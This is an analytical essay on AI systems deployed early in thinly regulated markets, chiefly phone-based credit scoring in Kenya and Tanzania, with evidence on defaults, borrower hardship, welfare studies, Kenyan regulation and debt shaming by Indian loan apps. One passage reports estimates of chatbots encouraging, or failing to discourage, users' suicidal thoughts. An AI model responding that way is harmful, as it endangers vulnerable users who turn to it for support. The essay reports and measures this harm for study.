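# Early AI deployment in lightly regulated markets as evidence of how AI fails

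## What early deployment under thin oversight means, and when a harm is a warning

Some AI systems first reach large numbers of people in places where few rules apply to them, or where nobody enforces the rules that do. Phone lending in Kenya is a well-documented example. Tala, which lends through an Android app, analyses the data on a borrower's phone, including how often they call their mother, and decides on a loan within 20 seconds. How We Made It In Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya* reported that 60% of people who downloaded the app got a loan, usually of about $70, paid immediately into their M-Pesa mobile-money account. For years no regulator licensed lenders of this kind, because the Central Bank of Kenya supervised institutions that took deposits and these lenders took none (Upadhyaya, Weitzberg and Bonyo, 2025, *Digital credit providers, regulatory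 frameworks, and structural power*). Parliament gave the bank power over them in December 2021, nine years after the country's first digital loan product appeared.

When an AI system deployed under thin oversight harms someone, people in other countries may learn from it before the same thing happens to them. A harm is a warning signal if it should make them think a similar harm is more likely, either in another place or from a later system. Many harms in thinly regulated places are not warning signals, because their causes are purely local or because they were already well known.

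### What makes a market lightly regulated

A lightly regulated market is a place or sector where rules for a product are missing or rarely enforced. Kenya's loan market has met that description in several ways, sometimes at once.

Until the end of 2021 there was no law for credit-only lenders. The World Bank's *Digital credit*, a guide for regulators, helps explain why such gaps are common. Supervisors responsible for the soundness of banks have little reason to worry about tiny loans from a firm without depositors. Responsibility for dealing with harm to borrowers may then fall to the agency for data protection, telecoms or competition, or to no agency.

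The 2021 Act filled the gap in law, but the central bank's supervision team was small. By March 2024 the bank had licensed 51 of 480 applicants, and it let the others keep lending while they waited.

The Act also did not cover a large part of the market. A manager interviewed by Upadhyaya and colleagues said it did not apply to loans that banks make through Safaricom, such as M-Shwari and the overdraft service Fuliza. The researchers cite estimates that Safaricom and its partner banks control over 80% of digital lending. The Central Bank of Kenya's 2022 regulations for digital lenders also exempt, among others, licensed savings cooperatives and credit that a shop gives only as part of selling its goods. An exemption can also depend on wording. When Parliament capped interest rates in 2016, the owners of M-Shwari persuaded a court that they charged "fees" and not "interest", so the cap did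 not apply to them.

A harm's value as a warning to other countries depends on which of these gaps allowed it. If there was no relevant law, the harm is weak evidence about a country that has such a law and enforces it. If the law existed but nobody enforced it, or if it exempted the product, then any country with a similar statute has reason to worry, because the statute alone would not have prevented the harm.

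Lightly regulated markets overlap with the Global South, the usual shorthand for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, but the two are not the same. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of how countries govern the technology, found no legal framework covering 79.5% of its governance indicators in Africa. Financial Nigeria adds from the same index that 78% of frameworks in the Global South are non-binding, and that evidence of implementation exists in 45% of cases there, compared with 55% overall. That last gap is narrower than one might expect, and even overall, nearly half of the measures have no evidence that anyone carried them out.

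Thin rules also occur in rich countries. ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, describes a US federal order of January 2025 that rescinded earlier AI directives and another of December 2025 that sought to curb rule-making by the states. Enforcement also varies widely within Africa. The New Times' *Rwanda leads Africa in rule of law, report says* lists the World Justice Project's 2025 rankings, in which Namibia came 45th of 143 countries, Mauritius 47th and Botswana 50th. Those ranks describe legal systems in general, not AI rules, but a regulator needs a working legal system to enforce an AI rule. National AI strategies are a poorer guide because they need not bind any company. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies.

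### Why systems arrive early

Early deployment means using a system on real people before it has been widely used elsewhere, or before anyone elsewhere has studied its failures well. The term covers full commercial launches as well as trials. M-Shwari, which opened in Kenya in 2012, was an ordinary product for paying customers, and Upadhyaya and colleagues describe Kenya as the first country to launch digital credit.

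Demand explains much of this. Mazer and McKee (2017), in *Consumer Protection in Digital Credit*, point to needs that a slow lender cannot meet, such as a late-night trip to hospital or stock that a small trader will sell within days. Banks had long turned such customers away. Over six million Kenyans took at least one digital loan within about a decade. Upadhyaya and colleagues warn that critics of the industry risk speaking over the borrowers, many of whom want the credit, and any account of the harms has to acknowledge that.

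Digital lenders can also enter the market cheaply. CGAP's *Instant, Automated, Remote* names in its title the attributes that let digital credit grow fast. A lender needs no branches and few loan officers, and in Kenya M-Pesa already carried both loans and repayments. M-Pesa itself had started with only a letter of no objection from the central bank. Leaving the market is easy too. Mbila, writing on Kenyan law, notes that lenders upload their apps to app stores and remove them at will, which leaves a regulator little to inspect.

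Where most people have no credit history, lenders must use other information, known as alternative data. The World Bank lists airtime purchases, mobile-money transactions and social media as substitutes. Alternative data is less useful to lenders in countries where credit bureaus already cover nearly everyone, so the method matures where credit records are missing. At first nobody knows which phone habits predict repayment, and some firms grant loans partly to find out, a practice called experimental lending.

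Some companies are also accused of choosing weakly regulated markets on purpose. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes "ethics dumping", in which organisations test predictive systems abroad because safeguards there are weaker or because the test would be illegal at home. According to the paper, the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, with a view to using them later in the United States and Britain. The dates only partly fit this account. Nigeria voted before the 2016 American presidential election, on which the firm also worked, but Kenya voted after it, so the Kenyan campaign cannot have been a test for that election, though the firm may have hoped to learn other things from it.

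Intent therefore needs its own evidence in each case, such as an internal document or a ban at home followed by a launch abroad. Knowing where a product appeared is not enough. A Kenyan bank and a Kenyan phone company launched M-Shwari in their own country, so nobody exported it. The thin rules around it were partly a choice by the state, which Upadhyaya and colleagues describe as market-led in outlook and keen to make Kenya a regional financial hub. Facebook's test of a split News Feed, which moved posts from media outlets and companies out of the main feed, is harder to interpret. *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* (Vanian, 2018) lists the test countries as Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Sri Lanka and Slovakia, which is in the European Union. Facebook could have been looking for lax regulators, but the list fits equally well with a search for small markets where a failed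 experiment would do the company little harm.

### Four questions for each case

Attribution is the question of whether the AI system or something around it caused the harm. An AI company can be plainly at fault for a harm that its AI system did not cause. The Standard's *'Silicon Savannah' targets loan apps abusing user data* describes a 26-year-old accountant who borrowed 2,300 shillings through an app. Machine learning may have scored her for the loan, but it was the lender's human collectors who rang her boss and asked him to remind her to pay. Hardship among borrowers is also difficult to attribute. In a 2019 survey, 51% of Kenyan respondents said they had sold assets, borrowed again or cut back on food to repay a loan, but that figure alone cannot show how they would have fared without the apps. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit* reports that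 studies designed to answer that question have so far not found clear negative effects from instant mobile loans. It still urges policymakers to weigh other kinds of evidence and describes dangers in leaving such markets unregulated.

A harm in a lightly regulated market is a warning to other places only if it appeared there first. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) lists three audits which found that commercial face and speech services worked much worse on Indian users than on Western benchmarks. All three adapted the method of *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that had already shown commercial face-analysis software failing most often on darker-skinned women. The audits' findings were important for India, but they confirmed a fault already known elsewhere. A harm that seems to have reached a lightly regulated market late may in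 fact have started there, because the first written record can come years after the harm began, especially where few people are looking.

Whether a harm transfers depends on whether its cause would operate in another market or system. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, argues that because many models used in Africa are used everywhere, a failure there may recur in other regions. One of her examples is that safety training carries over poorly to languages with little training data, so people can get dangerous advice by asking in those languages, and speakers of African languages live on every continent. Her argument is persuasive when the fault lies in the model itself, but much less so when it lies in the conditions in which the model is used. If a scoring model errs because family members share one phone and one M-Pesa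 account, a lender that uses individual credit files has nothing to learn from the error.

Even a clear warning is useless if it reaches nobody who can act on it. Uptake means that someone able to prevent a repeat of the harm received the evidence and prevented it. In March 2020 the auditing organisation Eticas delivered a study of a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The institutions that commissioned the study never published it, and six years later Galdon Clavell and Magaard could not say whether anyone had adopted its recommendations. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in a decade. Eticas carries out such audits and wants funders to require them, so a low count supports its argument, but the paper names the published cases and readers can check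 them.

Facebook's surveys showed that users in the test countries disliked the split feed, and the company dropped it after about five months. Facebook could respond easily because it ran the experiment, collected the complaints and controlled the product. The Express Tribune reported that smaller media outlets in those countries lost web traffic during the test.

A harm is a warning about AI elsewhere only if it can be attributed to the AI system (attribution) and the same failure could happen in other places (transfer). Timing determines whether the warning came early. The warning does good only if people act on it (uptake).

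### Why a count of harms is not a rate

Ten reports of harm from one country and a hundred from another do not show that the second country has the more dangerous system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. Put as a product:

recorded harms = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that reach the record

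Exposure is the number of people, trips, loans or conversations that could have gone wrong. A harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. A list of incidents includes only some of the harms and doesn't give the exposure.

Their worked example concerns Americans who turned to chatbots for support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, a factor of about 1.7. But the total number of conversations of this kind rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws on news reports, went from two to twelve, so the database alone would have suggested that the problem had grown sixfold. The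 estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and the team's own model gave a probability of only 58.6% to the interpretation that use was growing while harm per use fell.

Exposure can change sharply within a few years, as it did in Kenyan lending. According to household surveys cited by the policy institute KIPPRA, unregulated digital lenders had 200,000 borrowers in 2016, 2 million in 2019 and 600,000 by 2021. If one borrower in a hundred had suffered abuse throughout, and every victim had complained, complaints would have risen from 2,000 to 20,000 and then fallen to 6,000 without any change in how lenders behaved. Crediting the fall to the new law would have been a mistake, because the law took effect only on 23 December 2021.

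A single case can show that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires knowing the total number of cases. The child-welfare audit did both. Its auditors found that the developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the data used to train and test the model, yet the model scored those teenagers every month. One inspection is enough to establish a fault like this, and anyone who runs a scoring system in another country can check for it. The auditors also found that the model had flagged 73% of the children whom the state separated from their families, missing roughly one in four. That figure applies to one population at one alert threshold, not to other systems.

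Most evidence from lightly regulated markets shows how AI systems fail but not how often, because companies keep usage figures private and few outsiders can examine the systems. Knowing how a system failed is still a good reason to look for the same fault elsewhere, particularly when checking is easy. But without failure rates, the evidence doesn't support a claim that one country's lending, driving or moderation systems do more harm per use than another's.

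## Automated lending in Kenya and Tanzania

Phone lenders in Kenya and Tanzania decide within seconds whether to lend to applicants, many of whom have no credit record. They rely on a credit score, a model's estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay. Lenders improved these models by making loans and tracking who repaid, so early borrowers supplied the training data. The evidence on what happened to borrowers is unusually good because it includes records of more than 20 million loans, enough to give failure rates as well as examples.

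### How a phone lender scores a borrower

The lender first collects data on the applicant. This was easy for M-Shwari, because Safaricom already held its customers' phone records. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) reports that M-Shwari's scorecard combined call records with patterns of airtime use. Tala and Branch, two Silicon Valley startups that entered the market in 2014 and 2015, had no such records, so their apps took data from the borrower's phone.

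Text messages are the most useful source of data for scoring borrowers. M-Pesa sends a text after every transaction, so an app with permission to read messages can rebuild most of the account's history. Mwesigwa studied four Nairobi credit-scoring startups between February and November 2025 and interviewed 30 people. Most of them build, buy or regulate scoring systems, so the study provides much better evidence about lenders' thinking than about what happens to borrowers.

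Someone has to label the messages before a model can use them. One interviewee's team labelled 50,000 texts for a Silicon Valley startup that wanted to enter Kenya. The startup had asked for generic categories such as names, times and amounts, and the Kenyan team suggested adding food and sports betting.

Data scientists then turn the labelled records into features, such as last month's income or the amount spent on betting. They can generate hundreds but usually keep fewer than 20. A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank described using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up the features and converts the total into a probability:

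probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature. The software sets the weights, a and b, so that the probabilities fit the repayment records of past loans as closely as possible.

Finally, the lender turns the probability into an offer. Instead of refusing an applicant they are unsure about, Kenyan lenders often set a very low limit. Mwesigwa and colleagues found limits that started at about 80 US cents. A borrower who repays can take a larger loan next time. M-Shwari charges a 7.5% fee on a 30-day loan, so someone who borrows 1,000 shillings owes 1,075. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) describes M-Shwari's terms for late borrowers, who get another 30 days for another 7.5% and are reported to a credit bureau if the debt is still unpaid after 120 days.

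Scores are much less accurate for new customers than for old ones. Lenders measure accuracy with the Gini coefficient, which here has nothing to do with income inequality:

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid than to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. The bank's data scientist considered a Gini of 0.6 good for existing customers and 0.3 decent for new applicants. These are equivalent to AUCs of 0.8 and 0.65, so the model would rank the pair correctly 80% and 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

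A scorecard with a high Gini, which measures how well it ranks borrowers by risk, can still lead to many defaults. One bank's product lead complained of default rates of 15% to 30% with scorecards that had Ginis of 0.80 to 0.85. Mwesigwa and colleagues infer that the scorecards ranked borrowers much worse in use than in testing. That is plausible, but the default rate also depends on how far down the ranking the bank lends, which the Gini does not measure.

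### Lending in order to learn

A new lender has no repayment records to fit a model to. It can start with rules of thumb from experienced loan officers, which one consultant called "guesswork, but expert guesswork", and then make loans to see whether the rules work. Alex Kessler of the Center for Financial Inclusion, a research organisation that studies financial services for poor people, describes this experimental lending as the algorithm's learning phase.

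The guesses can be badly wrong. One of the Nairobi startups, which Mwesigwa and colleagues call Moonshot, assumed that people with large sums passing through their accounts would certainly repay a 500-shilling loan. Borrowers repaid only about 20% of the loans. A Moonshot employee explained that such customers did not mind small penalties, often owed money to five or six lenders, and chose whom to pay first. The result gave the company useful data, and the employee said it "wasn't the end of the world" because the company was only running experiments at the time.

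A lender may keep making experimental loans long after its model works, because it learns the outcome only of loans it makes. If the model rejects everyone who bets on football, the lender never finds out which of them would have repaid and cannot correct the model. Statisticians call this general problem "reject inference". To address it, a large digital lender in Kenya began in April 2018 to approve a random selection of the applications its model had rejected. Credit companies in rich countries do this too, so the method did not arise from Kenya's thin rules, but those rules meant that until the end of 2021 no financial regulator supervised the app-based lenders that used it.

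In this arrangement, the borrower supplies the label the model needs, "repaid" or "defaulted". If the borrower defaults, the lender loses its money, and the borrower may face late fees, collectors and a bad credit record. This raises the ethical question of whether people who tap "accept" on a loan app have consented to an experiment. But a random approval also gives someone a loan they would not otherwise have had, which may help them.

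Mwesigwa and colleagues also noticed that some firms in Nairobi, including European and American ones, "appeared to be attracted" by the chance to experiment under looser rules and take the lessons home. This is their impression of a secretive industry, and they do not cite a company document that states such a plan.

### Repaying a loan and being able to afford it

Critics of phone lending allege that the models predict the wrong thing. Kessler argues that the data reflect a consumer's willingness to repay rather than their ability. Some people skip meals or borrow from another lender to pay on time, and a model fitted to repayment records counts them as successes.

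Suppose a hairdresser borrows 2,000 shillings from lender A for a month at a fee of 10%. After food and rent she has 100 shillings a month to spare. When the 2,200 falls due, she pays 100 herself and borrows the other 2,100 from lender B, also for a month at 10%. A month later she owes B 2,310. She again pays 100 and borrows the other 2,210 from A, which has raised her limit because she paid on time. At the end of the third month she owes A 2,431 shillings, over a fifth more than she first borrowed, even though she has paid 200 shillings of her own money.

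A borrower may repay each of two lenders by borrowing from the other. Both lenders record prompt repayment, so their models come to rate people like her as good customers. But she could never afford the loan, because the fee was always more than she had to spare. She will default when one lender turns her down or her income dips, and only the lender she owes at that moment will record a loss.

A shared credit record would reveal the chain, but for years lenders did not keep one. CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion hosted by the World Bank, found that digital lenders typically reported only bad debts to the credit bureaus, or nothing at all, so nobody could see a borrower's total debt. In *How Regulators Can Foster More Responsible Digital Credit*, CGAP recommends that regulators require lenders to report all loans above a minimum size, including those in good standing.

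The criticism no longer fits every lender, because by 2025 some were checking what borrowers could afford. An app that reads M-Pesa texts can also detect loans from competitors, which makes such a check possible. The head of one Nairobi startup said its customer profiles include people's other loans and what they can afford. A data scientist at a large bank said the bank would lend 1,000 shillings to a customer who could afford 1,500.

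A lender may still have little incentive to turn away a struggling borrower who keeps paying. Robinson and colleagues describe a Malawian loan product, Kutchova, on which 15% of loans ended in default. It stayed profitable because so many borrowers repaid late and paid large late fees. A model that screened out those borrowers would have cut the lender's income.

Repayment also depends on the penalties for default, and a credit score cannot separate their effect from that of borrowers' finances. In November 2022 Kenya's government launched its own digital loan scheme, the Hustler Fund. Its designers set aside the usual signals from betting and account turnover, and the president announced that the fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. A manager at a telecoms company put repayment well below 40%, compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. Because the scoring and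 the penalty changed together, and many people may have treated the money as a political gift, the comparison cannot show how much of ordinary repayment is due to fear of being reported. It does suggest that a scoring model tested under one set of penalties may fail under another.

### What the loan records and surveys found

CGAP, working with the Bank of Tanzania, obtained transaction records for more than 20 million digital loans made in Tanzania over 23 months. The average loan was below $15. Borrowers defaulted on roughly 20% of the loans and were late repaying 40%. CGAP's *It's Time to Slow Digital Credit's Growth in East Africa*, which draws on the same data, reports a default rate of 17%. These percentages are shares of loans, so someone who borrowed ten times is counted ten times.

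The same article reports that 85% of active loans at the end of the period had gone unpaid for over 90 days. Active loans will look much worse than the loans as a whole, because loans of a few weeks leave the books quickly when people repay, while unpaid ones pile up.

The scores did worst on the smallest first loans. Nearly 40% of first loans under 10,000 Tanzanian shillings (about $5) ended in default, compared with less than 25% of larger ones. CGAP attributes the difference to weak screening. A lender might also accept that default rate because it uses tiny first loans to find good customers, an approach Mwesigwa's interviewees described. The bank product lead expected 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers to default and said that good customers had to pay for the bad ones. Whether the defaults come from weak screening or deliberate testing, they leave poor people in debt.

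A smaller group, about 3% of borrowers, was stuck in debt. They took five loans and repaid every one late, at average annual rates above 700%, which costs almost $9 a month on a $15 loan. CGAP found that lenders did not adjust the size or term of these borrowers' later loans in ways that would have helped them pay on time. Default was higher in the poorest and most rural regions and among people under 25. Loans taken at one or two in the morning were the most likely to default, while loans taken early in the morning, perhaps by traders buying the day's stock, were the most likely to be repaid on time.

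Loan records don't show how borrowers found the money to repay, but CGAP and its partners asked about this in phone surveys of more than 3,000 Kenyans and 4,500 Tanzanians. More than a third of phone owners in Kenya and a fifth in Tanzania had used digital credit. Most of the results below come from CGAP's *A Digital Credit Revolution*, and the figures on borrowing to repay come from CGAP's article on slowing the market's growth.

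| Share of digital borrowers who reported | Kenya | Tanzania |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ever repaying late | about half | about half |
| ever defaulting | 12% | 31% |
| buying less food in order to repay | 20% | 9% |
| borrowing more in order to repay | 16% | 4% |

Kenyans defaulted much less often than Tanzanians, but they were about twice as likely to cut back on food and four times as likely to borrow again. This pattern is expected if Kessler is right, because people who go without or borrow elsewhere look like good payers. The comparison covers only two countries, which also differ in income, number of lenders and how much a bad credit record matters. Still, anyone looking only at default rates would have concluded that Kenyan borrowers were coping better.

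The surveys also found that only about a third of borrowers used the loans for business and fewer than 10% for emergencies, which weakens the industry's usual account of why people borrow. Household needs, airtime and personal goods were more common uses. In the surveys, 19% of digital borrowers in Kenya and 27% in Tanzania had not fully understood the costs, had paid unexpected fees or had found that the lender took money from their account without warning.

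Borrowers who default can also lose access to other credit, because credit reference bureaus collect records of unpaid debts, called negative listings, and sell them to lenders. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Mobile Instant Credit* cites a report that the bureaus had negatively listed 3.2 million Kenyans by 2020, with most of the defaults linked to mobile loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a figure of over 2.6 million for the same year and add that about 15% of those people, or roughly 390,000, owed less than $2. Neither total separates app-based lenders from banks, and neither includes people who repaid in full but whose repayments went unrecorded because their lender reported only bad debts.

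Some listings name the wrong person, because phone companies resell numbers that have been idle for a while and many lenders identify borrowers by phone number. A new owner can inherit the previous owner's unpaid loan, and sometimes the listing as well. A former telecoms manager described numbers that had passed through six or seven owners.

### Why the average borrower may gain while some are badly hurt

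Researchers compare borrowers with similar people who did not get a loan, because surveys and loan records cannot show how the borrowers would have fared without one.

Robinson and colleagues reviewed eight studies of digital credit, of which three measured borrowers' welfare rigorously. Two of those used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a lender's cutoff score, who get a loan, with people just below it, who do not. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the loan. In Kenya, this comparison showed that access to M-Shwari helped households cope with a sudden loss of income, with no sign of harm on other measures. In Malawi, *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?* (Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson, 2022) found no negative effect on financial well-being, although most borrowers repaid late and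 paid high fees.

The third study was a randomised trial in Nigeria. A lender approved some applicants regardless of their score, and about three months later the researchers compared them with people the lender had not approved. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) reports a substantial rise in self-rated well-being and no significant change on other measures. The trial was precise enough to rule out large short-term effects on income and spending in either direction, which is stronger evidence than simply failing to find harm.

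The most favourable result comes from Tala, the lender that approved some rejected applications at random from 2018. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) did not name the company in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, but they named it in Devex's *Can a $40 loan change a life?* after *The Accounting Review* had accepted the paper, which it published in 2025. The sample consists of 20,092 loan applications from 5,023 people whom Tala approved at random and 4,352 whom it turned down.

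Chen and colleagues paired each approved borrower with a rejected applicant who had a nearly identical score and applied at about the same time. They compared how the borrower's circumstances changed between their first and last applications with how the rejected person's changed between two applications. Borrowers' reported monthly income rose 20.8% relative to that of rejected applicants, and borrowers were 23.5% more likely to have work. Phone data also suggested that borrowers made larger transactions and traveled more. The gains were bigger for people who borrowed more, and there was some evidence of bigger gains among people without a credit-bureau score and those borrowing for a business.

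A 21% gain in income from loans of about $40 is surprisingly large, and the study's design leaves room for doubt. Although Tala chose whom to approve at random, Chen and colleagues could measure income and employment only when someone applied again. People who defaulted had less reason to reapply, and little chance of another loan if they did, so the sample probably misses many of those whom the loan hurt most. The team checked this with data that the app collected whether or not a person reapplied, and found similar results for transactions and travel. That check did not cover income or jobs, and it missed people who had deleted the app. There is good evidence that the loans helped many borrowers, but much weaker evidence that they raised income by 21%.

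None of this contradicts the reports of harm, because some borrowers can lose heavily even when the average result is good. Suppose 900 of 1,000 borrowers each gain 500 shillings and the other 100 each lose 4,000. The gains add up to 450,000 shillings and the losses to 400,000, so the average borrower is 50 shillings better off. An evaluation would probably find a small average benefit or none, and that finding would be accurate even though a tenth of the borrowers had each lost 4,000 shillings.

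The evaluations may also have missed some of the people most at risk. A comparison at a cutoff covers only people near it. Customers in the reviewed studies were richer than average and had more schooling, typically 11 to 14 years against a national average of 6.6 in Kenya. Robinson and colleagues point out that the products came from major providers, which may be more trustworthy than the rest of the market. Three months is also too short to see what happens to someone who cannot borrow for years because of a listing.

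The surveys include people in difficulty but have no comparison group. To settle the question, researchers would have to follow everyone in a randomised trial for several years, including those who default and delete the app, and publish the losses of the worst-off as well as the mean.

### Kenya's rules since 2020

The Central Bank of Kenya first acted on credit records. In April 2020 it withdrew unregulated digital lenders' access to the credit bureaus, so they could no longer list borrowers who failed to pay. This protected people from being listed over tiny debts, but it also hid those lenders' loans from everyone else, which makes a chain of borrowing like the hairdresser's harder to spot.

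The 2021 Act then gave the bank power to license digital lenders, and licensing began in March 2022. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) attributes the change to widespread consumer complaints, including complaints that lenders shamed borrowers through their phone contacts. By March 2024 the bank had approved only 51 lenders, and about 430 applicants had no licence. It has issued licences faster since then, but new applications have outnumbered approvals. By July 2026 it had received more than 800 applications and approved 252, leaving roughly 550 applicants without a licence. Capital FM Kenya's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026) reports 281 licensed lenders as of 1 October.

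In 2024, Parliament extended the Central Bank of Kenya's authority from digital lenders to all lenders that do not take deposits, according to Afriwise's *The Draft Central Bank of Kenya (Non-Deposit Taking Credit Providers) Regulations, 2025*. The bank published draft rules for these lenders in August 2025 and final ones in the autumn of 2026. Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reported steep increases in lenders' fees and a fine of one million shillings for paying the annual fee late.

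The new rules also seem to change how lenders must account for partial repayments. Business Daily's *Unease over 'unclear' CBK rules on distribution of repaid loans* describes an order in which a payment reduces the principal first, then fees, then interest, though analysts complained that the wording was unclear. Suppose a borrower owes 1,000 shillings of principal and 100 of interest, and pays 600. Applying the payment to interest first leaves 500 shillings of principal still earning interest, while applying it to principal first leaves 400.

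A bill now before Parliament would extend the "in duplum" rule to mobile lenders, allAfrica reported on 2 December 2026. The rule caps the interest a lender can recover on a defaulted loan at the principal outstanding at the time of default. Someone who defaults owing 2,000 shillings of principal could then owe at most 4,000, plus the cost of collection. The cap would not stop a model from approving a loan that the borrower cannot afford, but it would limit how much the borrower could end up owing.

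Critics object that this regime largely leaves out the biggest lenders. The manager said that the 2021 Act did not cover bank loans made through Safaricom, and the newer rules appear to keep that gap. The Central Bank of Kenya's draft (2025) expressly excludes institutions licensed under the Banking Act or the Microfinance Act. Mwesigwa and colleagues estimate that 95% of digital credit runs through M-Pesa and its related products, a higher share than in earlier estimates. They describe Safaricom as operating in a legal grey area because no financial regulator supervises its soundness as it would a bank's.

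The banks that issue M-Shwari and similar loans answer to the central bank under banking law, however, and the proposed interest cap is meant to put all credit providers under the same limit, so "untouched" would be too strong. The criticism does hold for rules written specifically for digital lending, which apply mainly to the smaller part of the market. That part is growing fast. The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026) reports central bank figures that put outstanding digital loans at 153.8 billion shillings (about $1.18 billion) in June 2026, twice the total of a year earlier.

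The United States had regulated credit scoring half a century earlier. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 restricted what credit bureaus could pass on about borrowers and required lenders to be open about refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its later amendments made it illegal to refuse credit because of race, sex, religion or national origin, and required lenders to explain their decisions. Kenya acted faster than the United States had. Its lending law came nine years after M-Shwari, while the American laws came roughly two decades after lenders began using statistical scores in the 1950s. But Kenyan phone lending reached a quarter of adults within six years, so the shorter delay still left millions of people exposed.

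The American laws would have helped with only part of Kenya's problem, because they mainly protect people who are turned down for loans or whose records are wrong, such as the new owner of a recycled phone number. The hairdresser's problem was that lenders kept approving loans. A rule to prevent that has to cover approvals, for instance by requiring lenders to check what borrowers can afford. Mwesigwa and colleagues also found a more basic gap. Kenya passed a data protection law in 2019, but the rules on sharing credit information still did not make clear whether lenders could use alternative data at all.

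### What other lenders and regulators could learn

Automated scoring caused some of the harm but probably not most of it. It made a $5 loan to a stranger cheap enough to offer, and the 40% default rate on the smallest first loans in Tanzania is a direct measure of how poorly the models screened borrowers. But people set the fees, short terms and late penalties, and people decided to report a $2 debt to a bureau. A more accurate model with the same target would reduce defaults and still approve the hairdresser. The evaluations don't show how much of the harm came from the scoring, because they compare people who got a loan with people who did not, rather than automated scoring with a loan officer's judgment.

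East Africa provided early evidence about scoring borrowers from their phone data, because Kenya was the first country where lenders did this at scale. When Kessler wrote about Kenya's defaults, phone-based loans were only starting to spread through the Philippines, India and Indonesia. The dangers of debt had already been visible elsewhere. American payday lenders were charging annual rates of up to 400%, and microfinance in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had collapsed into a debt crisis around 2010.

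The fault in the prediction target could recur wherever a lender trains a model on repayment and nobody requires the lender to consider the borrower's hardship. Such a model doesn't need phone data. The head of the startup that reads M-Pesa texts said that in the United States she would build the same system on emailed receipts. Innovations for Poverty Action considers the evidence especially relevant to buy-now-pay-later loans and overdrafts, which are also small, quick and mostly for consumption. Other faults depend more on local conditions. Moonshot treats several applicants on one phone as a sign of fraud, which can wrongly flag families who share a phone but would matter much less where everybody has their own.

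Regulators and funders used some of this evidence. Kenya closed a gap in its law, and the Bank of Tanzania helped analyse the loan records. But the complaints that led Kenya's Parliament to act were more about how lenders treated people than about whom the models approved. CGAP also asked regulators to examine the screening models themselves, which is harder than policing how lenders treat people. It asked donors to consider ending their subsidies for this kind of credit, but Kenya's market has kept growing, with no sign of the slowdown CGAP wanted. Other researchers cannot go back to the Tanzanian records to test new ideas about first loans. When a reader asked for the data, CGAP replied that it had promised to erase the lenders' records to protect confidentiality.

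## Loan apps and debt shaming in India and other countries

Debt shaming is when a lender pressures a late borrower by telling other people about the debt. Complaints about it were among those that moved Kenya's Parliament to act in 2021. App-based lenders have done the same in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, the Philippines and elsewhere, and the method varies little between countries because it relies on data stored on the borrower's phone. India's official record of the practice is unusually detailed because its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, set up an inquiry in January 2021.

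### From the contact list to the collector

Loan apps can demand personal data before the borrower has applied for anything. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 435 Android loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Many asked for access to contacts, text messages or location as soon as they were opened, and closed or stopped working if the user refused. Someone with a hospital bill to pay that evening will probably grant access.

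The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021) found that about 21% of loan apps in India requested access to the contact list, about 30% to the camera and 30% to location. These are shares of apps, though, and a few popular apps could account for a large share of borrowers.

The loan that follows is usually small and due soon. Loans of under 30 days made up 37.5% of digital lending at the licensed non-bank lenders the working group surveyed, compared with 0.7% at banks.

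If the borrower pays late, collectors turn to the contact list. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a study of instant-loan borrowers in India, describes repeated calls, threats of legal action, home visits and WhatsApp messages telling the borrower's contacts about the debt. One borrower said the lender had sent out their photograph with details of the unpaid loan. Lenders also analysed the names in contact lists to guess who was close to the borrower, and sometimes guessed wrong. Akanji and colleagues reproduce a message that told a borrower's contacts he was a criminal on the run and "declared wanted". The call to the Kenyan accountant's boss about her 2,300-shilling loan was a milder version of the same tactic.

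The worst of the abuse may fall on borrowers' relatives, employers and friends, who never installed the app or agreed to its terms. In September 2026 police near Hyderabad opened a case against unidentified people who had allegedly harassed a woman over a relative's loan. Deccan Chronicle's *Loan App Harassment Case Filed In Boduppal* (2026) reports that they threatened her with altered images of her young daughter.

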